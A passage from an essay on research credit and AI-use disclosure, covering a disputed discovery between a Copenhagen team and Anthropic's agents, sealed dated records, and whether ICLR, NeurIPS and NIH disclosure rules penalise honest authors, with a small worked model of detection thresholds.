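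The two groups could have found the same system independently, since both could search for it in DNA databases. Anthropic's staff might have used their own knowledge of the field to steer the agents towards it. Or the unpublished work might have reached the project by a route Anthropic has not identified. The public evidence is not enough to determine which of these happened, and each would justify a different division of credit.

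Dated records could narrow the possibilities. The Copenhagen team's drafts and conversations with Claude could establish what it knew and when. Anthropic's prompts and logs could show whether people told the agents where to look, which results people selected, and what data the agents could reach. An outside examiner could compare both sets of records without publishing either team's private work. The records would still have gaps, because prompt logs don't include spoken conversations that influenced the prompts.

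Safety can conflict with giving credit for discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery dates, which may make it harder to establish who first found each cryptographic weakness. They could reduce the problem by giving a trusted third party a sealed, dated copy of their findings.

### Whether disclosure penalises honest authors

A common objection to disclosure rules is that they hurt the people who obey them, and there is some evidence for this. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI, so hiding it is risky. The experiments covered several kinds of work and did not focus on peer review.

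With invented numbers, suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance if its author hides the use of AI and 25% if the author discloses it. If the only punishment for hiding it is losing the paper, an author who cares only about acceptance will hide it unless the chance of getting caught, $d$, is high enough:

$$0.30(1 - d) = 0.25 \quad \Rightarrow \quad d \approx 17\%$$

Watermarks and detectors may not reach that rate for carefully edited papers. If getting caught also led to a ban that made the author lose one accepted paper, the threshold would drop to about 4%. But a harsh penalty requires strong evidence, or honest authors whom a detector has wrongly flagged will be punished too.

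Some of the distrust is reasonable. If AI-generated papers contain more invented experiments, reviewers should check them more closely, and a label helps them decide which papers to check. The penalty is unfair when reviewers mark down a sound paper because a researcher whose first language isn't English used a model to fix the grammar. ICLR's broad rule treats that researcher like someone who generated a whole study, unless the disclosure explains the difference. NeurIPS's exemption for editing avoids this problem but lets authors decide what counts as editing.

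Conferences could also copy part of the workshop experiment by giving the disclosure to the organisers but hiding it from reviewers until they have scored the paper. Reviewers could then check the relevant code and logs before the final decision, and readers would see the disclosure on publication. This would prevent the disclosure from biasing the first score, though it couldn't make readers trust the paper.

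The objection is strongest against the NIH rule, because it can disqualify applicants for answering honestly while less honest ones get through. The agency has a legitimate reason to limit mass-produced proposals, but its cap of six applications a year already does much to limit them without requiring anyone to disclose AI use. Asking applicants to explain and defend their plans in an interview would test whether they understand the ideas, however they wrote the application.
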